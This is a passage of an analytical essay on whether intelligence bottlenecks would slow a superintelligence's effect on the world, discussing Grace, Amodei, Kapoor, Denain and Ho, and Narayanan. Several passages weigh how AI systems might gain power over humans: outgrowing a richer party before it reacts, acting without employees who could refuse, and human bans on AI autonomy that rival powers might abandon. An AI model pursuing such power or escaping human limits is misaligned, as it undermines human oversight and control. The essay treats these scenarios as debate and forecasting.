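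This is persuasive about one mind that is slightly better than the best human, but Amodei's AI is closer to a society. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, a hundred times the 100,000 that Grace gives for the Manhattan Project. But most of those 100,000 built and ran plants rather than doing physics, and copies in a data centre would need robots or hired workers to do the same.

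Grace also doubts that AI systems would keep what they earn. A company that owns an AI gets paid for the AI's work. People may distrust the AI because they can't tell what its goals are. She sees no general reason why a more intelligent party should gain on one that starts with more of everything else.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. David starts with 100 times as much wealth as Charlotte, and his wealth grows by 5% a year. Charlotte is cleverer, and hers grows by 20%. She catches up after

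log 100 / log(1.20/1.05) = 34.5 years.

So a party that keeps growing faster will eventually overcome any head start, provided the slower party lets it continue. David has more than three decades to notice what is happening and outlaw Charlotte's business. If she grew by 20% a month and he still grew by 5% a year, she would catch up in a little over two years. Most of Grace's scepticism fits either case, because she doesn't claim to know the growth rates and accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run as they become more capable.

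She also compares AI to corporations. They pursue goals that don't fully match everyone else's, and they can do things that no individual can, yet we don't expect them to destroy humanity. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who think at human speed and can resign or talk to journalists. Grace anticipates this and reasonably says that anyone who argues that AI will lead to disaster then has to show that it lacks such restraints. A firm made up only of AI systems would have no human employees to refuse an order, but it would still have to deal with customers, suppliers and a government.

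### Widening a bottleneck

An intelligent agent can work on the bottlenecks that slow it down, by designing a faster test or a cheaper machine, or by persuading an official to change a rule. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Arguments from bottlenecks often assume instead that bottlenecks stay the same as intelligence rises.

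Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because other factors will come to matter more than intelligence. A reader quotes the footnote on LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists.

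Nobody could, but the enthusiasts need to show more than this. Finding one way to speed up a trial is easy, but making the whole of medicine ten times as fast requires a way round every serious obstacle at about the same time. Vinding makes this point about AI itself in *When Machines Improve Machines*, much as Thorstad does. If a million times as many agents worked on improving software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and going further would require advancing the whole economy. A superintelligence that removes one bottleneck meets the next, so its progress depends on how many there are and how long each takes to remove.

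Some bottlenecks also restrain good uses of AI more than bad ones. Amodei points out that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results. A new medicine therefore has to pass a trial and win approval, but a terrorist, or an AI that ignored the law, could use a new weapon without either. The clinical trial, the sceptics' favourite example, is good evidence that cures will come slowly, but much weaker evidence that misuse will. Anyone building the weapon would still need materials and somewhere to work, which is where governments can most easily stop them.

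In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for people to work on bottlenecks instead of just pointing to them. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. "Technological determinists" expect superintelligence to sweep all obstacles away. Defenders of the status quo treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously. They treat the objection that clinical trials will delay AI's cures as the "starting point" of the analysis, then ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently.

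Kapoor and colleagues give the prediction in Amodei's essay as an example of determinism. This is a little unfair, because Amodei names five limits that he says even a country of geniuses would run into, and he discusses how to improve clinical trials. They disagree mainly about time: Amodei thinks AI will get round most of the obstacles in biology within a decade, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit progress.

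Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi expect institutions to be even harder to replace. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, human officials will still have to sign permits, and their working hours will limit how quickly they can do so.

### What large projects require

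Most of this debate treats bottlenecks in general, although they differ greatly between projects. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have barely considered how difficult particular technologies are. Enthusiasts predict that within a few years of automating AI research we could have machines that work atom by atom, or a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it did all AI research, but they don't think anyone has shown that the giant engineering projects would follow in a couple of years.

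Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose a technology, state exactly what AI can do and how many robots it controls, and then estimate how long the project would take. Such estimates have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples.

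They know of only one public attempt to do this for AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers, and found that it could double in size within weeks. Suppose a doubling takes a month and the first system produces one gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor. After a year, or 12 doublings, it would produce 4,096 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity output today. If each doubling took a year, the same growth would take 12 years.

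These calculations assume a world that already has the robots, but someone must first build them in factories that don't yet exist. Still, the calculations show that the need for materials doesn't by itself imply slow change. Uranium plants took years because people had to invent the process and construct enormous buildings by hand. Machines that could build more of themselves would reduce the shortage of builders every month, until they ran out of something else, such as copper, land or permission to use it.

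### A late change or no change

Few of these arguments imply that AI won't change human destiny. Waiting for experiments delays a discovery but doesn't prevent it. Factories took time to benefit from electricity, but they eventually gained a great deal. A century of progress would take ten years if AI made progress ten times as fast, and fifty years if AI only doubled the speed, so someone born today could expect to live through all of it in either case.

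A sceptic could answer that making discoveries sooner doesn't change human destiny, because people would have made them anyway. That may be true of a cure, but it is less plausible when the order of events matters, for instance if a new weapon arrives before the defence against it, or when AI systems end up making decisions that people would otherwise have made.

The sceptics mostly expect AI to bring a great transformation. Narayanan told Mounk that AI may be comparable to electricity or the industrial revolutions, with its effects spread over decades. Williams accepts that none of the reasons for scepticism is conclusive, and thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, another interview with Mounk, he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. In their essay for the Knight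 First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and write "We do not know" about what comes after it.

Only a permanent bottleneck would stop a superintelligence from changing human destiny. Physical laws are permanent, but they allow changes much larger than any in history. Chaos will always limit long-range forecasts, but it does not limit control over things that someone can keep watching and correcting. The remaining candidate is a human decision never to let AI systems own property, command troops or run laboratories without supervision. Grace describes a future in which distrust of this kind keeps AI systems weak. Such a decision would last only if every major power kept to it, including those that saw an advantage in abandoning it.

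Delay can also affect the outcome by giving governments time to respond. Narayanan objects to forecasts of sudden change mainly because they make ordinary policy seem useless, whereas governments with decades to act could retrain workers and rewrite laws. He says policymakers took well over a decade to react to the harms of social media. At that speed, they would have time to respond to a transformation that took forty years, but not to one that took five.
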